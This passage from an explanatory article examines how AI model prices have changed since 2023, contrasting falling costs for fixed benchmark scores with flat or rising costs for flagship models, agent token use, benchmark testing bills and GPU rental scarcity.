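Altman's rate reflects cheaper computing, better models, more efficient software and lower profit margins. Only the first is comparable with Moore's law. The MIT study estimates that computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.43 a year, almost exactly the Moore's law rate. By that estimate, cheaper computing accounts for about one in five halvings of the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond, and about one in seven on the math test.

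Unlike Moore's law, which follows the leading edge of manufacturing, a fixed-performance price follows a standard that gets older every year. For customers who always want the newest model, the cost per task does not fall nearly as fast.

Quality-adjusted computer prices are a better match, because they also track the cost of buying the same performance over time. Roodman and Bye (2026) make roughly this comparison in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They find that the price of reaching a benchmark score has fallen six times faster than the price of compute, four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and 54 times faster than that of electricity. These multiples make sense only as ratios of logarithmic rates, since dividing AI's 13-fold annual price drop by 54 would imply that electricity had become more expensive. On this reading, compute became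 about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which is close to Moore's law.

AI prices fall much faster on that comparison, but it would be fairer still to use the same method for both. Computer price indexes usually cover the whole market, as Zhu's does, and Zhu's rate of 1.7-fold a year is barely faster than the 1.5-fold for compute. Official statistics can also understate progress in computing. Research on microprocessors cited by Zhu found that the US producer price index missed much of the fall in quality-adjusted prices once chipmakers stopped cutting the list prices of existing chips. AI companies now price their models in much the same way.

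A true equivalent of Altman's figure would be based on the lowest price of solving a fixed problem on a computer, such as playing chess at a given level, including the effect of better software. That price would have fallen faster than the price of computing alone. The comparison would also need similar periods, because Epoch AI's rate for AI covers about three years near the start of a new market, while the rate for electricity covers up to a century.

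## Why using the best models has not become cheaper at the same rate

For customers who always use one of the best available models, prices have fallen far less than tenfold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, counting three input tokens for every output token. On the same basis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $16 in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The price fell 2.3-fold in 44 months, or about 21 percent a year. At Altman's rate, it would have dropped to less than one cent.

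The price per token is also only half of the bill. Newer models tend to use many more tokens for each task.

### Flagship prices fell until 2024 and then rose

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| GPT-4o, updated version | August 2024 | $4.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | $4.50 |
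| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $16.00 |

The price of using the best models fell 88 percent in the first 17 months, but it has since more than tripled at OpenAI. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all charged more per token for their newer models.

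Anthropic kept the price of its Opus models at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but added a new model, Fable 5, at twice the price. Artificial Analysis (2026) inferred from Fable 5's broad factual knowledge that it could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. Larger models generally cost more to run. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, then charged 20 percent less for GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months later.

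Counting three input tokens for every output token hides one real saving. When a request repeats text that a model has already processed, the provider can reuse stored results, and it now charges far less for those tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* uses a mix of 70 percent repeated input, 20 percent new input and 10 percent output. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $0.40 per million tokens of repeated input, this gives

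0.7 × $0.40 + 0.2 × $8 + 0.1 × $40 = $5.88.

GPT-4 had no such discount, so the same mix would have cost $33. Measured this way, the price fell 5.6-fold, or 1.6-fold a year, which is much faster than 21 percent a year but far from tenfold.

### Price times tokens

The cost of a task is

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

Suppose a provider cuts its prices tenfold, from $10 to $1 per million input tokens and from $30 to $3 per million output tokens. The table shows what happens to a customer who used to ask a chatbot short questions. The token counts are hypothetical.

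| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Prices | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 1,000 | 500 | old | 2.5 cents |
| Short question | 1,000 | 500 | new | 0.25 cents |
| Same question to a reasoning model | 1,000 | 10,000 | new | 3.1 cents |
| Job for an agent | 500,000 | 20,000 | new | 56 cents |

The short question costs a tenth as much as before. But if the customer switches to a reasoning model, each question costs slightly more than it did at the old prices. If the customer gives the model a whole job, the cost rises 22-fold.

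Agents use so many input tokens because they work in turns. At each turn, the model reads a file or runs a program, and the result joins the text it must process at the next turn. If each of *n* turns adds *k* tokens, the model rereads about

*k* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

tokens in total, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the reading. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task on a test of professional work, and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. If each turn added 2,000 tokens, Astra would reread 552,000 tokens and Fable 5.1 would reread 3.5 million, more than six times as many. The discount for repeated input makes this affordable, but it doesn't change how fast the reading grows.

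The two models tied on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Fable 5.1 generated 78,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000. Output tokens cost $50 per million for both models, so output cost $3.90 per task for Fable 5.1 and $1.35 for Astra. The full cost per task was $7.63 for Fable 5.1 and $3.26 for Astra, so input made up about half of Fable 5.1's cost and nearly three-fifths of Astra's.

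Customers can also choose how long a model reasons. At its lowest setting, GPT-6 Astra generated 10.3 million tokens on a later version of the whole index and scored 43. At "high" it generated 25.6 million and scored 55, and at "max" it generated 54.3 million and scored 57. Moving from "high" to "max" therefore more than doubled the number of tokens for two more points. At the same token price, a customer who wants the model's best possible answer pays far more than one who accepts a slightly worse answer.

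Token use doesn't always rise from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but only about 60 percent more per task, because it needed fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents using fewer output tokens as a selling point.

### What it costs to run the same tests

The best long-run evidence comes from the cost of running the same benchmark on successive models. Gundlach and colleagues mainly estimated how the price of a fixed score changed, but they also tracked costs without holding the score fixed. From April 2024 to late 2025, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, and the cost of running GPQA Diamond rose. Larger models and longer reasoning canceled out the falling price of each level of performance. For some models, one run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

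Testing costs kept rising in 2026. In late 2025, running all ten benchmarks in the Intelligence Index cost $1,201 with Gemini 3 Pro, second only to Grok 4's $1,888, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 to run a single benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, on Fable 5.

However, costs from different versions of the index aren't comparable. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to long tasks for agents, and it has since changed the tests again. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task rose from $3.26 in the September version to $6.24 in a later one, although its token prices hadn't changed. The table therefore uses only results from June and July 2026, when models that appeared in both months had the same scores.

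| Model, at its highest tested setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | $2.03 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |

Fable 5 took first place in June and cost about 50 percent more per task than the previous leader, Opus 4.8. Five weeks after Fable 5 launched, GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of it for 38 percent of the cost (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A week later, Opus 5 narrowly overtook Fable 5 and cost 26 percent less (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in September, and GPT-6.2 Sol matched it in November for about 15 percent of the cost.

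That is a nearly sevenfold fall in eleven weeks. Extrapolating it to a full year would repeat the mistake behind the 900-fold figure, but it shows that the price of performance just below the leading model's can drop sharply while the leading model gets more expensive.

The most expensive model isn't always the best. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles at $0.96 per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.2 percent at $3.47. Models sold as economical also aren't always cheap to use. Google said that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cost less than half as much as its competitors, but running it on the Intelligence Index cost more than running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

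### Chip rents and scarce memory

The computing power needed to generate tokens also became harder to get in 2026. "Spot pricing is skyrocketing," Huang said of GPUs in his March keynote, according to Nvidia's transcript. He added that cloud companies were raising their prices for Ampere GPUs, which Nvidia had started shipping six years earlier. Huang credited Nvidia's software for keeping old chips useful, but a shortage of new chips would also keep old ones useful.

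Rental prices are hard to measure because most large customers negotiate in private. In mid-October, an index of transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an implied price of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300.

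By these figures, renting a B200 cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as renting an H100. The B200 is at most 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so it gave renters no more 8-bit computation per dollar. They got more for their money only if they could use its 4-bit circuits or its faster memory and links. SemiAnalysis had estimated in July that a GB200, which has the same dies, cost its operator $1.84 an hour. If the rental prices and this estimate are even roughly right, much of the rent reflects scarcity rather than the cost of the hardware.

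Memory chips were scarce too, because AI data centers need so many of them. This is the reverse of the glut that Moore described in 1997.

Higher hardware rents can slow the fall in token prices but probably can't stop it. In the MIT study's breakdown for GPQA Diamond, cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 1.43 to a 5.3-fold annual fall in cost. If the cost of computing had stayed flat, the total cost would have fallen 3.7-fold. If it had doubled and providers had passed on the full increase, the total cost would still have fallen 1.9-fold.

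There is some evidence of such a slowdown. Zhu's hedonic index didn't fall in early 2026, and Anthropic seems to have been short of computing power. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity.

Flagship prices may have risen mainly because the models were larger or because customers were willing to pay more. OpenAI cut the price of its flagship in November, while the B200's implied rent was rising. Large AI companies often secure computing power under long contracts, so a jump in spot rents may take months to affect what they charge. Scarcity has probably kept some prices higher, but nobody has measured by how much.

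### Two readings of a bill that doesn't fall

An optimist would say that anyone satisfied with last year's performance can now have it for much less, and that customers who pay the same as before get a better product. Most people benefited from Moore's law in the second way. Few computer buyers concluded that progress had stopped when prices held steady, because chipmakers were putting more transistors on a chip that cost about as much as the old one, which made the computers faster.

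Many customers do use cheaper models. Tunguz's *Model Release Exhaustion* reports that in one week of August 2026, six models handled 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. These six cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, a fortieth of Fable 5's price, and performed about 77 percent as well as the best models. OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most customers do, so cheap models may have a smaller share elsewhere. Cheap models also perform well. In a chart described by the programmer Simon Willison, a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 50 on the Intelligence Index at about $0.028 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had led the index earlier in the year, scored 46 in June.

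A skeptic would reply that a cheaper agent may be worth nothing if it fails halfway through a task, and that the tasks only the newest models can finish are often the most valuable. Such work is still expensive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports costs of $17.79 per task for Opus 5 and $22.30 for Fable 5 on a benchmark of long office projects with thousands of files. Gundlach and colleagues warn that rising costs already make it hard for small academic groups to test new models.

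A company that plans to use the best available model next year shouldn't expect to pay a tenth as much, and prices since 2024 suggest it may pay more. The price of a fixed level of performance is a better guide for a company whose current model is good enough for its task, if it expects the task to stay the same. That price also indicates how soon an ability that is now expensive will be cheap enough for wide use.

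However, a higher bill per task doesn't mean that AI has become less affordable, because the tasks keep getting larger. An agent that completes an office task for $18 may replace several hours of a professional's work, whereas the 2.5-cent answer in the example replaced perhaps a few minutes of searching.

Rising bills are also consistent with Altman's claim of a tenfold annual fall in price, since he predicted in the same passage of his essay that lower prices would lead to much more use. Some of the extra tokens come from such use, since few customers would have paid GPT-4's prices for an agent that rereads millions of tokens. The newest models need the other extra tokens to achieve their scores, and customers who want that level of performance have to pay for them.
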